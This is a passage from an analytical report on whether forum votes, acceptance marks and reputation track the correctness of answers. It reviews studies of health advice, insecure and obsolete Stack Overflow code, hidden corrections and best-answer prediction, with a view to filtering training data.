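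Other studies judge single answers by several criteria, which makes their results hard to use as error rates. In *Quality and clarity of health information on QandA sites* (2018), nurses and library professionals rated 238 health answers from Yahoo! Answers, about half in English and half in Chinese, and judged 46% to be of poor quality. Accuracy was one of eight criteria. The others included readability, completeness and whether a reader could verify the answer, so a correct answer with no source could lose marks.

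*You Get What You Pay for* defines accuracy more strictly, as agreement with the best evidence or with generally accepted medical practice, but its main measure of quality averages accuracy with five other ratings. An answer that scored 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would average 4.5, while one that scored 5 for accuracy and 3 for everything else would average 3.3. A dataset builder who selected answers by this average would choose the less accurate one.

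The clearest evidence on top-voted answers comes from *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which collected 300 posts from two subreddits in which users had shared a photo of a skin problem and asked what it was. For each post, the study used the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis. Three dermatologists then made their own diagnoses and rated the comment. In 93 cases (31%), the comment's diagnosis matched none of theirs. On average, they scored the comments 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.33 out of 5 for being misleading or potentially dangerous.

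The 31% is how often comments disagreed with three dermatologists, who worked from photos and could not examine the patient. All three agreed on only 52% of posts. When they differed, a comment that matched any one of them was left out of the 31%, so the figure will have missed some wrong comments. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their diagnoses, which may have influenced them. In other cases the commenter may have been right and the dermatologists wrong. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues did not rate comments with fewer votes, so their study cannot show whether the top comment was better than the others.

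The subreddits' rules may also have let some errors stand. Users were asked to report harmful advice but told that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported."

Moderators of the subreddit r/AskDocs check professional credentials and tag users who are physicians, which adds a second signal to votes. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* took the 50 newest health questions there on one day in June 2025 and the most upvoted reply to each from a tagged physician. Four medical practitioners rated these replies alongside answers from the AI models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers were testing a scoring method and did not treat the replies as a benchmark of physicians' performance. This kind of sample can't show how accurate popular medical answers usually are, because most forums don't tag physicians, and anyone who selected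 training data by votes alone would also collect replies from laypeople.

### Do experts prefer the answers that voters prefer?

A few studies have compared experts' choices with those of a forum's users. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) gave experts 65 pairs of answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, two subreddits where people write long explanations for non-specialists. In each pair, one answer had many upvotes and the other had fewer. The experts, who were freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, chose the better answer and explained why.

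On average across seven fields, experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 80% in history, 50% in physics and 40% in technology, but each field had only five or ten pairs of answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. This suggests that upvotes track expert preference, though probably only weakly.

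Experts also value more than truth. Xu and colleagues read 50 of the experts' explanations from a related task comparing a popular Reddit answer with one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of them, compared with 20 of 50 for non-expert raters in an earlier project. One expert, for instance, marked down an answer for implying that blood thinners break up clots. But the experts' choice most often depended on how easy the answer was to understand. The non-experts gave more weight to brevity and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. If Reddit's voters resemble the non-experts, a wrong answer could get many upvotes for being short and specific.

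In that related task, the experts chose GPT-3's answer over the popular human one 61.8% of the time. *WebGPT* (2021) had similarly reported that raters preferred answers from an OpenAI model with web search over the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. This result needs caution, according to the paper, because raters could guess which answers came from Reddit by their style, and many questions had only a few low-effort answers. The top-voted answer to such a question may be only the best of a poor set, but a filter that takes the top answer from every thread would still keep it.

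*Quality and clarity of health information on QandA sites* reports that 60% of the best answers chosen by Yahoo! Answers users matched the choice of health professionals. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) showed people Stack Overflow questions and answers without the site's votes and asked them to choose the best answer. Their choice matched the community's 66% of the time. They judged the answers by reading them, and agreement between readers is weaker evidence that code works than running it.

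The 60%, 62% and 66% measure different things. Xu and colleagues' experts chose between two answers, so chance would give 50%. The Yahoo! Answers sample appears to be the one in Wong, Chu and colleagues' *Cross-cultural quality comparison of online health information for elderly care*, which has the same number of English answers and drew on 60 question threads. If so, each question had about four answers, and a random choice would match the professionals about a quarter of the time. The 60% would then be a much stronger result than Reddit's 62%, even though the researchers used it to show that many users could not tell good answers from bad.

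Users and professionals may also have wanted different things from an answer. Information Matters' *What is the landscape of health related information on QA platforms* (2026) groups Yahoo! Answers with sites focused on personal stories and emotional support. Someone caring for an elderly parent may have chosen the kindest reply, knowing another was more thorough.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because users also rated the answers themselves more generously than nurses and librarians did. In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 Yahoo! Answers users rated 400 health answers on ten criteria, including accuracy. The nurses and librarians gave similar ratings, which were lower than the users' on most criteria.

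### Checking answers with language models

Human checks are slow, and even the larger samples above contain only a few hundred answers. Language models could in principle check millions, but so far the largest recent projects have used them either on forum text for other purposes or to check truth outside forums.

For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) collected 14.68 million Reddit comments to study Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool. They used a small model to select and rewrite 10,000 questions from real posts. Two people reviewed 100 posts to validate the selection. One judged that 84% of the posts the model had kept met the team's criteria, and the other judged that 88% did. The researchers found that the tool favours comments that are already prominent, and prefers formal or directive writing to personal experience. They did not check whether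 the comments it showed were true.

The most comparable large fact checks are of posts on X (formerly Twitter). *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) used models to check 2,250 posts. One extracted the factual claims, a second compared each claim with web search results, and a third handled uncertain cases. The models found 4,765 claims and classified 72.4% of the posts as false, but the sample was not designed to estimate how much of X is false. The study was about Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts, and used these checks to test whether posts that people found hard to check really were hard.

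*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading posts on X were, from 0 to 1. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.86 using verdicts from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, then tested the model on 200 posts labelled by people. False posts scored 0.873 on average and true posts 0.575. The model's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to true and false posts, was 0.728 with that cut-off. GPT-4.1, an older and larger model, had reached 0.800 on the same posts. The researchers therefore treat the scores as a rough indicator and do not call the flagged posts verified misinformation.

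A checker with this level of accuracy can give a very misleading error rate for a forum. Suppose that a share w of the answers are wrong, and that the checker flags a share s of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a share m of the correct ones. The share it flags is

flagged = w × s + (1 − w) × m.

If 10% of answers are wrong, s is 73% and m is 27%, the checker flags 31.6% of all answers. More than three-quarters of those are correct. A researcher who knows s and m can recover the true error rate by solving for w:

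w = (flagged − m) / (s − m) = (0.316 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.10.

But s and m depend on the text. Values from political statements may not hold for advice about visas or rashes, so someone still has to check a sample of forum answers by hand. The correction also fails if the checker makes different mistakes on popular and unpopular answers. A model that tends to accept answers written in a confident tone would pass more of the wrong answers that voters like, which would make vote scores look like a better guide to truth than they are. A model that learned a common mistake from old forum posts might do the same.

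In the Stack Overflow study, the models had an easier task, choosing the best answer to a question. LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, matched the human choice 76% of the time, ten percentage points more than the community's best answer did. The researchers showed each model the answers three times in shuffled order and counted only the questions on which it chose the same answer every time. This removes choices that depended on the order, but also questions on which the model was unsure, so the ten-point gap probably overstates the model's advantage. Still, the result suggests that dataset builders could use models alongside votes, looking more closely at answers on which the two disagree.

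### What the error rates can be compared on

The studies that give something like an error rate differ in almost every choice that affects it.

| Study | Which answers | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaylova and colleagues | All relevant answers to factual questions | Outside sources, four annotators | 9% false, 49% not plainly true |
| Farrell | All treatment advice on two parenting sites | Medical references, one librarian | 16% and 6% refuted |
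| Cole and colleagues | Whole threads, picked by hand | Judgment of doctors and laypeople | 14% of assessments found inaccuracy |
| *Quality and clarity of health information on QandA sites* | Health answers from Yahoo! Answers | Eight criteria, nurses and library professionals | 46% of poor quality |
| Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | Top-voted comments with a diagnosis | Three dermatologists, working from photos | 31% matched none of them |

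The top-voted skin diagnoses did worse than ordinary parenting advice, but this doesn't show that votes pick bad answers. Diagnosing a rash from a photo is much harder than suggesting something for a cold, and the dermatologists had no reference work that could settle each case. Qatar Living may also be no less reliable than BabyCenter, since Farrell set aside advice that she could neither support nor refute, while Mihaylova and colleagues counted some unconfirmed answers against Qatar Living.

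Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judges applied the same rules. The dermatologists rated the accuracy of top comments at an average of 3.25 on the large general skincare subreddit and 3.32 on the smaller one for medical questions. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the medical subreddit's top comments were not clearly more accurate, even though one of its users was a verified dermatologist.

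Estimating the lift of votes requires checking the truth of both high-scoring and low-scoring answers, ideally to the same questions. None of the studies in the table did this. Xu and colleagues came closest, but they recorded which answer experts preferred overall, and experts can prefer one answer even when both are true or both are false.

Such a study would need a larger sample than any of these. Suppose 90% of high-scoring answers and 85% of low-scoring ones are correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would have to check roughly 700 answers in each group. Xu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers and earned $3.25 per pair. At those rates, 700 pairs would take one expert 175 to 350 hours and cost about $2,300. Careful fact-checking would take longer and deserve better pay, but even several times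 $2,300 is tiny compared with the cost of training a large language model.

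## Answers checked by program analysis: code on Stack Overflow

A program can check code much faster than people can check prose. It applies a fixed rule, such as "never use this encryption method", to every answer, regardless of how confident the answer sounds. Researchers have scanned more than a million Stack Overflow answers this way, while most of the expert checks of health and travel advice covered a few hundred.

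The drawback of program analysis is that it finds only the faults that someone has described in advance, and many of these are different from ordinary bugs. Insecure code may do exactly what the asker wanted while letting an attacker read private data. Code that misuses a library (a collection of ready-made functions) may pass a quick test and fail later, for instance because it never closes the files it opens. Out-of-date code may still work on older software. Askers are most likely to notice a different fault, which is code that does not work at all. The Python answer about remove() gives the wrong result, but a security scanner would pass it because it contains nothing dangerous.

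Some of the rules that code checkers apply have little to do with correctness. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, re-examined an audit of 336,643 JavaScript snippets from accepted answers. The original researchers had reported that every snippet broke at least one rule, but 83% of the violations were matters of style, such as the use of semicolons. Jallow and Bugiel found that 45.5% of the snippets had broken no rule. The checker had failed to parse them as complete JavaScript, which can easily happen when an answer shows only a fragment of a program. An audit's headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a fault.

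### How Chen and colleagues labelled Java security answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) compared the votes on secure and insecure answers. They used programs to find the relevant code, then judged it themselves.

1. They took answers to questions with any of 93 tags related to Java or security, and used a program to pick out code that calls a security library. This gave 25,855 snippets from 23,224 answers.
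2. Since they could not read all of these, they used a second program to find near-identical snippets, and kept the 8,690 that had at least one close copy elsewhere on the site.
3. They read each of the 8,690 and labelled it insecure if it broke any rule on a list from earlier research. The list covers encryption keys that are too short or written into the program itself, "random" numbers that an attacker could predict, and broken methods such as MD5, an old way of computing a digital fingerprint of some data.
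4. They labelled a snippet secure if it used a security library and broke none of the rules, and set aside 5,569 snippets as irrelevant.
5. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its snippets was.

This left 1,429 answers, of which 785 were secure and 644 (45%) were insecure. The worst category was SSL/TLS, which protects connections to websites, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. Of the answers about asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key and a private one, 94% were secure.

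Chen and colleagues kept only code with close copies, which selected answers that people viewed more often than the rest, so the 45% is not an estimate for Java security answers in general. Other ways of collecting and labelling code give very different figures. Jallow and Bugiel describe two other labelled sets of Java security code, in which 29% of the snippets from answers were insecure in the 2016 set and 66% in the 2018 set.

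The faults also vary in seriousness. An answer counts as insecure if it requests a TLS connection without specifying a recent enough version, and so does one that switches off every check. Some of the advice was acceptable when posted. Among the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used MD5 and four used TLS 1.0, which Chen and colleagues say were discovered to be broken in 2011 and 2012. The researchers judged old advice by later knowledge, as with the Qatar Living answers.

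Secure code also does not always answer the question. The largest group of secure snippets contained 65 near-copies of code for connecting an Android app to Facebook. Most of the answers containing them did not solve the asker's problem, and askers accepted only 18. Some users apparently pasted in general advice to earn points.

### Code that accepts any certificate

The largest group of insecure snippets shows why voters might approve of dangerous code. To connect to a website securely, a program must encrypt the data and check that it has reached the right server. The server sends a certificate, a digital document that contains the server's name and the signature of an organisation the program trusts. Java checks both and stops the connection with an error if either is wrong. Developers often get this error for harmless reasons, such as connecting to a test server whose owner signed the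 certificate themselves.

The answers in this group replace Java's certificate checker with one whose checking functions are empty, so the program never rejects a certificate. Chen and colleagues print a fuller version in which another line makes the program accept any server name as well. The error disappears and the data is still encrypted, but an attacker on the same wireless network can now present their own certificate, pose as the server and read everything.

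Chen and colleagues found 32 answers containing near-copies of this code, and askers had accepted 13 of them. Only one answer included a warning not to use the code in a finished product. Six others had at least one comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning anywhere.

According to Chen and colleagues, many users voted for this code because it is simple and gets rid of the error. The proper solution is to give the program a certificate it can trust and write more complicated code to verify it. The connection succeeds either way, so a voter who tries both will notice only that the proper solution took longer. More votes would not help, because the test most voters run gives the same result whether or not the code is secure.

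Such code spreads well beyond the forum. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found insecure snippets from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps.

### What scores revealed about security

Insecure answers had an average score of 14, and secure ones an average of 5. But when Chen and colleagues ranked the answers by score, they found no significant tendency for either kind to rank above the other. The p-value was 0.97, which means that if there were no such tendency, chance alone would produce a difference in ranks at least as large as the one they found 97% of the time.

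The two results are compatible if a few insecure answers had very high scores. An average gap of 9 points across 644 answers adds up to about 5,800 points, which six answers scoring around 1,000 would account for. Such answers barely affect a ranking, because the top answer ranks first whether it scores 100 or 1,000. The typical insecure answer was probably no more popular than the typical secure one.

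How much this matters to a model builder depends on how they use the scores. If they keep every answer above a low cut-off, secure and insecure answers should pass at similar rates, and the lift will be close to 1. If they instead repeat each answer in the training text in proportion to its score, insecure answers would make up about 70% of the text, compared with 45% before weighting. This is because the insecure answers have about 644 × 14 = 9,016 points in total, and the secure ones about 785 × 5 = 3,925. A very high cut-off could have a similar effect, since it would keep mainly the few answers that pull up the average.

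Exposure explains some of the gap in scores. The questions with insecure answers had about twice as many views on average, so more people could vote on those answers. Insecure answers were also slightly older. But their average score was almost three times as high, so views alone may not explain the whole gap.

Only random number generation showed a clear difference in ranks, with insecure answers averaging 21 points and secure ones 1. This is weak evidence that voters there favoured insecure code, because the category made up just 2% of the sample, or about 30 answers, and was one of many compared on several measures.

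### Acceptance and reputation as filters

Askers accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (37.8%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37.1%). Dividing the first rate by the second, as in the lift formula, gives

lift = 0.378 / 0.371 ≈ 1.02.

A developer who kept only accepted answers would discard 893 of the 1,429 and raise the share of secure ones from 54.9% to 55.4%. With a sample of this size, the true lift could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 1.17, so the secure share after filtering might be between 52% and 59%. Even at 59%, acceptance would be a poor way to select secure code.

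Reputation predicted secure answers better than Chen and colleagues' summary suggests. They conclude that it fails to identify trustworthy users, mainly because users who posted secure answers had only slightly higher reputations than those who posted insecure ones. They also report that 71 of the 208 answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, were insecure. The other 137 were secure, which is enough to calculate a lift.

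| Answers kept | Secure | Insecure | Secure share | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 785 | 644 | 54.9% | |
| Accepted | 297 | 239 | 55.4% | 1.02 |
| By users with at least 20,000 points | 137 | 71 | 65.9% | 1.58 |

Keeping only trusted users' answers would thus remove a good part of the insecure code, although a third of the remaining answers would still be insecure. This result needs some caution because the paper's introduction gives different numbers for trusted users, with 26 insecure answers out of 72. Those numbers would give a lift of about 1.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few answers.

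Studies of other programming languages found a weaker link between reputation and secure code, or none. An audit of Python answers found no significant difference in reputation between users who had posted insecure code and those who had not, and Jallow and Bugiel got the same result when they repeated the audit on newer data. For C and C++, the original researchers reported that users with higher reputations posted fewer weaknesses, but the extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) describes the effect in newer data as extremely small. Reputation may help in some areas, but a builder should not assume that the Java result applies to other languages. Chen and colleagues suggest that reputation can be a poor guide to security because users can earn all their points in other subjects. They recommend that Stack Overflow keep a separate reputation score for each topic.

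### Repetition is a poor guide too

On Qatar Living, agreement with the rest of the forum was the best sign that an answer was true. For Java security code, repetition was instead a very weak sign that a snippet was insecure. Groups of near-identical insecure snippets had 3.8 members on average, compared with 3.0 for secure groups.

Copies often come from the same person, which violates Condorcet's condition of independence. Chen and colleagues found 109 users who posted the same code in answers to more than one question. One Android expert with 17,700 reputation points posted nine insecure snippets, apparently unaware of the problem. A program that counted agreeing answers would treat these as nine separate pieces of evidence.

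Secure and insecure code can also look almost the same. Chen and colleagues found both kinds in 40 groups of near-identical snippets, and in the ten groups they examined closely, the secure and insecure versions differed in the settings passed to a function. One user with 27,700 points had posted two such snippets for different askers, the first encrypting data in a mode called ECB and the second in a mode called CFB. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original remain visible. The user gave each asker the mode they had requested and did not mention ECB's weakness. A quality filter that judges pages by their wording would have almost no basis for distinguishing these two answers.

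### Misused libraries and out-of-date answers

Faults outside security are also common. *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (2018) used a program called ExampleCheck to look for misuse of Java libraries in 217,818 posts. Chen and colleagues report that the program found misuse in 31% of the posts. ExampleCheck detects possible faults in how code calls a library, so the share of answers that fail when run may be different.

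Code also goes out of date as the software around it changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, used readers' comments to find outdated answers. They searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date", and dropped cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since the whole discussion might then be about old software. This left 52,177 answers. They checked a sample of 669 by hand and found that 75% were obsolete.

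Readers had flagged 58.4% of the 52,177 answers as obsolete within a day of posting, so these were probably already obsolete when they were posted. One answer recommended a component of Microsoft's .NET software, and three minutes later a commenter pointed out that the component was obsolete and named its replacement.

The 58.4% covers only answers that someone flagged as obsolete. The share among all obsolete answers is probably lower, because the asker and other users are most likely to be watching a question on its first day. When an answer goes out of date five years later, nobody may be around to point it out. For the same reason, the count of flagged answers is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Even for Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers and the worst topic Zhang and colleagues found, readers had flagged only 0.36% of answers.

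Flagging an answer as obsolete rarely led anyone to fix it. Zhang and colleagues examined 669 answers they had confirmed were obsolete. Users had updated 20.5% of them and added a newer answer to the question in 6.3% of cases, which took 118 days on average. Users also rarely updated answers that cited outdated internet standards, which can be identified without relying on comments. Of 10,793 answers citing a standard that had since been replaced, users had updated only 611 to mention the new one.

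Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the confirmed obsolete answers would still work for people with older software, so a developer who deleted every answer that readers had flagged would also lose many that work. These answers would be accurate if they stated which versions they applied to, but a model trained on them without that information may recommend the old methods to everyone.

Askers had accepted 44.1% of the flagged answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for askers who had moved the acceptance mark to a different answer after a comment pointed out a problem, and found none, so the mark can stay in place long after such a comment. The 44.1% figure doesn't show whether acceptance favours obsolete answers, because calculating a lift would also require the acceptance rate of up-to-date answers on the same topics.

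### Corrections in the comments

In July 2010, an asker accepted an answer about the layout of web pages. In March 2013, someone pointed out a flaw in it in a comment. The comment eventually reached a score of 1,135, while the answer had 376. Anyone reading the page would see that users rated the correction more highly than the answer. A dataset that paired each question with the text of its accepted answer would keep the flawed advice and its respectable score but lose the correction.

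For *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) read 3,000 randomly chosen comments on answers. Of these, 17.3% pointed out a weakness: a limitation, a coding error, obsolete advice or some other reason to disagree. Another 5.1% supplied a correction. If the same share held across the roughly 32 million comments on answers at the time, more than five million would point out a weakness.

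The criticism often comes too late to influence acceptance. Of the comments on accepted answers, 77.1% arrived after the asker had accepted the answer. Authors could still have corrected their answers, but users edited at most 14.1% of the answers with comments after a comment appeared. This figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because many comments, such as thanks, don't call for an edit. But even when a comment had identified an answer as obsolete, users updated only about one in five of these answers.

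The site's rules help explain why corrections stay in comments. Users need only 50 reputation points to comment on other people's answers, but 2,000 to edit them without review. Zhang and colleagues describe a suggested edit that two reviewers rejected because they thought it belonged in a comment or a new answer, but Stack Overflow's guidelines told users not to suggest corrections in comments. Commenting also earns no reputation, so users have little reason to do it carefully.

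Corrections to popular answers can also be hidden, because the site shows at most five comments under each answer until a reader clicks to see more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, found that only 5.8% of answers had hidden comments, but that these answers attracted about 30% of all views. Their average score was 11.1, compared with 2.6 for answers in general. High-scoring answers, which a vote filter is most likely to keep, are therefore the most likely to have hidden corrections.

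The site displays the comments with the highest scores, but nearly 88% of comments have a score of 0, and the site breaks ties in favour of the oldest. A warning posted years later therefore starts below the older comments with the same score, where few people will see it and vote for it. Under answers with hidden comments, the site hid 42.5% of the comments that mentioned obsolescence and 38.9% of those containing the word "vulnerable", close to the 40.5% rate for all comments on these answers.

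Search engines do not index the hidden comments, and a developer who gathers training text by downloading web pages may miss them too. Stack Exchange's public data dump includes every comment, so a developer who uses it could train on each answer together with its comments, or drop answers that score lower than their comments. A simple search for warning words would catch some errors, but a quarter of the answers that Zhang and colleagues found this way were not obsolete.

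*Dicos* extends this idea with a program that uses the discussion and editing of an answer to find insecure code. The program compares the first and latest versions of a snippet. If the edits changed at least two of three things (security-related functions, the order in which the code runs, and security-related words in the surrounding text), the program classifies the original as insecure. This method works only on edited answers, so it would miss the 25 certificate answers with no warning unless someone later fixed them.

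### The same audits on newer data

Most of these audits used a single copy of the archive and described it as though it would not change. Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 papers on the security or faults of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of the studies on data from 2022 or 2023, and four of the six produced significantly different results.

| Code | Measure | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
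| C and C++ | Snippets of at least five lines with a known weakness | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| C, C++ and Android | Edited answers that Dicos flags as insecure | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Python | Questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| JavaScript | Snippets that break no rule | 0 | 9 |

Jallow and Bugiel take these differences as evidence that results depend on when researchers collect their data, and recommend studying the forum as a time series. That is sensible, but some of the differences probably come from the tools. For C and C++, they used a newer version of Cppcheck, the program that looks for weaknesses, as well as newer posts. Cases of one weakness, code whose effect the language does not define, rose from 482 to 10,911, although the number of snippets grew by only about 30%. A more sensitive checker would explain this increase better than a sudden decline in the quality of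 answers.

The Dicos result is even less certain. The original study reported that Dicos flagged 12,458 answers and that 91% of flagged answers were insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel checked flagged answers from the newer data by hand, only 11% were insecure. At that rate, about 3,300 of the 30,359 answers flagged in the newer data would be insecure, compared with about 11,300 implied by the original figures. The apparent rise could therefore consist entirely of false alarms. Jallow and Bugiel blame the program's poor performance on changes in the forum's code. But when they ran it on data from the same date as the original study, it flagged 26,550 answers, so their version of the program or its setup may have differed from the original.

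This also affects the evidence on acceptance. In the original Dicos study, 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of other answers were insecure. In the newer data, accepted answers were flagged slightly more often than others, at 7.72% against 6.61%. The newer figures are unreliable because most of the flagged answers were false alarms. They also can't cover the same set of answers as the overall rate of 2.9%, which would otherwise fall between them. Still, neither pair shows the large gap we would expect if askers were good at choosing secure code.

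The Python figure fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Jallow and Bugiel used the original program and first confirmed that it reproduced the published numbers on the old data. But some of the improvement may come from a difference in how the two datasets recorded code. The newer data had 60% more answers but less than half as many snippets, which is hard to explain by ordinary editing.

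The two studies whose results held up both concern Java cryptography, the subject closest to Chen and colleagues' audit. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat them in full, because the original researchers had not released the classifier that labelled the code. Instead, they checked whether later edits to the snippets with published labels would have changed those labels. They could not label new posts, so the current share of insecure answers is unknown.

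*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* could trace 2,370 snippets from the 2016 set, of which 687 were insecure. By September 2023, users had fixed nine of the 687, so nearly 99% were still insecure seven years later. In the 2018 set of 16,343 snippets, edits over the next five years would have changed only eight labels. The paper suggests that few users have the expertise to notice and repair such faults.

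## What votes and acceptance respond to: evidence from site records

Audits can show how often popular answers are wrong, but not why people approved of them. To find out, researchers have used the sites' records of how long each answer was, who wrote it, where it appeared on the page and when each vote was cast. These records cover millions of votes, but they don't include whether an answer was true.

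### Programs that predict the "best" answer

Much of the early research tried to build programs to pick out good answers. *A Framework to Predict the Quality of Answers with Non-Textual Features* (Jeon, Croft and colleagues, 2006) uses answers from Naver, a South Korean site where askers choose a best answer. Annotators graded 1,700 answers as bad, medium or good, considering whether each was relevant, informative, objective, sincere and readable. They graded 35% of the answers below good, although askers had apparently already chosen them as best.

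Jeon and colleagues then measured how closely such grades correlated with 13 features from the site's records. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match.

| Feature | Correlation with grade |
|---|---:|
| Share of the author's earlier answers chosen as best | 0.18 |
| Length of the answer | 0.17 |
| Stars the asker gave the answer | 0.17 |
| Author's activity on the site | 0.14 |
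| Recommendations from other users | 0.04 |
| Clicks | −0.01 |

Recommendations, the closest thing here to upvotes, were almost no use to the program, though users recommended a question and its answer together. The asker's stars were less useful than expected, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that many askers gave high marks to anyone who replied. Length became the strongest feature, with a correlation of 0.43, once the program accounted for very long answers often being bad.

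Using all the features together, the program ranked 1,307 answers that annotators had graded good or bad. Its top 500 included nine bad answers, compared with about 80 expected in a random 500.

Agichtein, Castillo and colleagues (2008), in *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media*, used 8,366 answers from Yahoo! Answers that editors had graded on several qualities, including readability, usefulness, interest and correctness. Given a high-quality answer and a lesser one, a program using only the text ranked the better one higher about 88% of the time. Adding information about the users involved did not improve this result. Length was again the most predictive feature, but the answerer's past votes and abuse reports also helped predict the grade.

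In *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, Adamic, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which answer would be judged best. They had a month of data from the site, with 1.2 million questions from almost half a million people (The University Record, *Yahoo Answers users seek advice, expertise*, 2008). The best predictors were an answer's length and the number of answers it competed with, according to *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016).

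None of these programs was trained to predict correctness itself. Adamic and colleagues predicted approval, and the Naver annotators graded answers on overall impression. Agichtein and colleagues' editors considered correctness, but they gave each answer a single grade, so we can't tell how much correctness counted. Another team paid online workers to rate Yahoo! Answers replies on 13 criteria, then validated the criteria by showing that they matched the asker's own rating. A program that picked the faulty Python answer about remove() would have succeeded by these standards, because the asker accepted it.

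The difference matters because correct answers could be scarce. Agichtein and colleagues mention an earlier test in which researchers posted their own questions on Yahoo! Answers. Depending on the question, only 17% to 45% of the answers were correct.

Later programs predict acceptance very well, partly because they use other signs of approval, such as votes. In *Best-Answer Prediction in Q&A Sites Using User Information*, Hadfi, Moustafa and colleagues (2022) trained a program on two Stack Exchange sites, one about English usage and one about working life. It ranked an accepted answer above an unaccepted one about 95% of the time. The most helpful features were the answer's score and how quickly its author had replied. But people may have cast many of the votes behind that score because the asker had already accepted the answer. Hadfi and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change after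 acceptance and that askers won't necessarily choose the correct answer.

### How people choose among answers on 250 Stack Exchange sites

Burghardt and colleagues avoided this problem by reconstructing what each answer looked like just before someone chose it. Their data ran from 2009 to September 2014 and covered 250 Stack Exchange communities, including the "meta" sites where users discuss how a community should work.

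1. They kept questions with at least two answers, one of which the asker eventually accepted. About half of all questions had no answer or only one.
2. For each vote or acceptance, they recorded 12 attributes of the answers as they stood at that moment. These included position on the page, score, age, number of words and links, readability, and the author's reputation and time on the site. Another was word share, the answer's share of all the words written in reply to the question.
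3. They put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each one is associated with being chosen:

   log(odds of being chosen) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂.

Each x is an attribute and each b is its weight. For example, a weight of 2 means that moving from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The method also shrinks the weights of attributes that add little.
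4. They fitted separate models for votes before acceptance, votes after acceptance, and acceptance itself, and for each number of available answers from 2 to 20.

Position on the page and word share had the largest weights for both voters and askers. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text had little effect. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest this is because askers may have been less able to recognise a correct answer, since anyone could ask a question but voters first had to earn 15 reputation points.

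A preference for detailed answers doesn't alone explain the result for word share, because the weight for an answer's number of words was slightly negative. A 60-word answer competing with a 20-word answer has 75% of the text, but the same answer's share falls to 30% if someone adds a 120-word answer. Burghardt and colleagues think that an answer that takes up more of the screen is easier to notice.

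Both weights grew as the number of answers increased, and the models predicted people's choices better. Burghardt and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Later answers might improve on earlier ones, so that people flock to the newest. The order in which answers arrived had little weight, however, and its weight shrank as answers accumulated.
- People who vote late might differ from those who vote early. Earlier research had found that later answers on Stack Overflow came from users with lower reputations, and the same might be true of later votes.
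- People might read less carefully when they have more to read, and fall back on whatever is at the top or looks substantial.

They favour the third explanation but say they can't rule out the second. More charitably, voters may have better reason to follow the ranking when there are more answers. The top answer out of ten has usually outranked more answers, with more votes, than the top answer out of two, so its position may be better evidence of quality. In either case, the extra votes are weaker evidence of what those voters would have thought on their own.

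### The same answer before and after acceptance

Voters tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept. After acceptance, they favoured it more strongly, and the difference grew with the number of answers. Because the text was the same before and after, Burghardt and colleagues conclude that voters treat the asker's choice as a sign of quality.

Acceptance probably changed more than the mark, because Stack Overflow at the time also moved accepted answers to the top of the page. Burghardt and colleagues describe the page as sorted by score alone, so their measure of position may have missed this move. Some of the extra votes could have come from the new position rather than from trust in the asker. Model builders have the same problem either way, because the asker's decision counts once as the acceptance mark and again through the votes it attracts.

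Counting only votes cast before acceptance could reduce this double counting, but it requires dated vote records. Those votes would still reflect each answer's position, and many answers would have very few of them.

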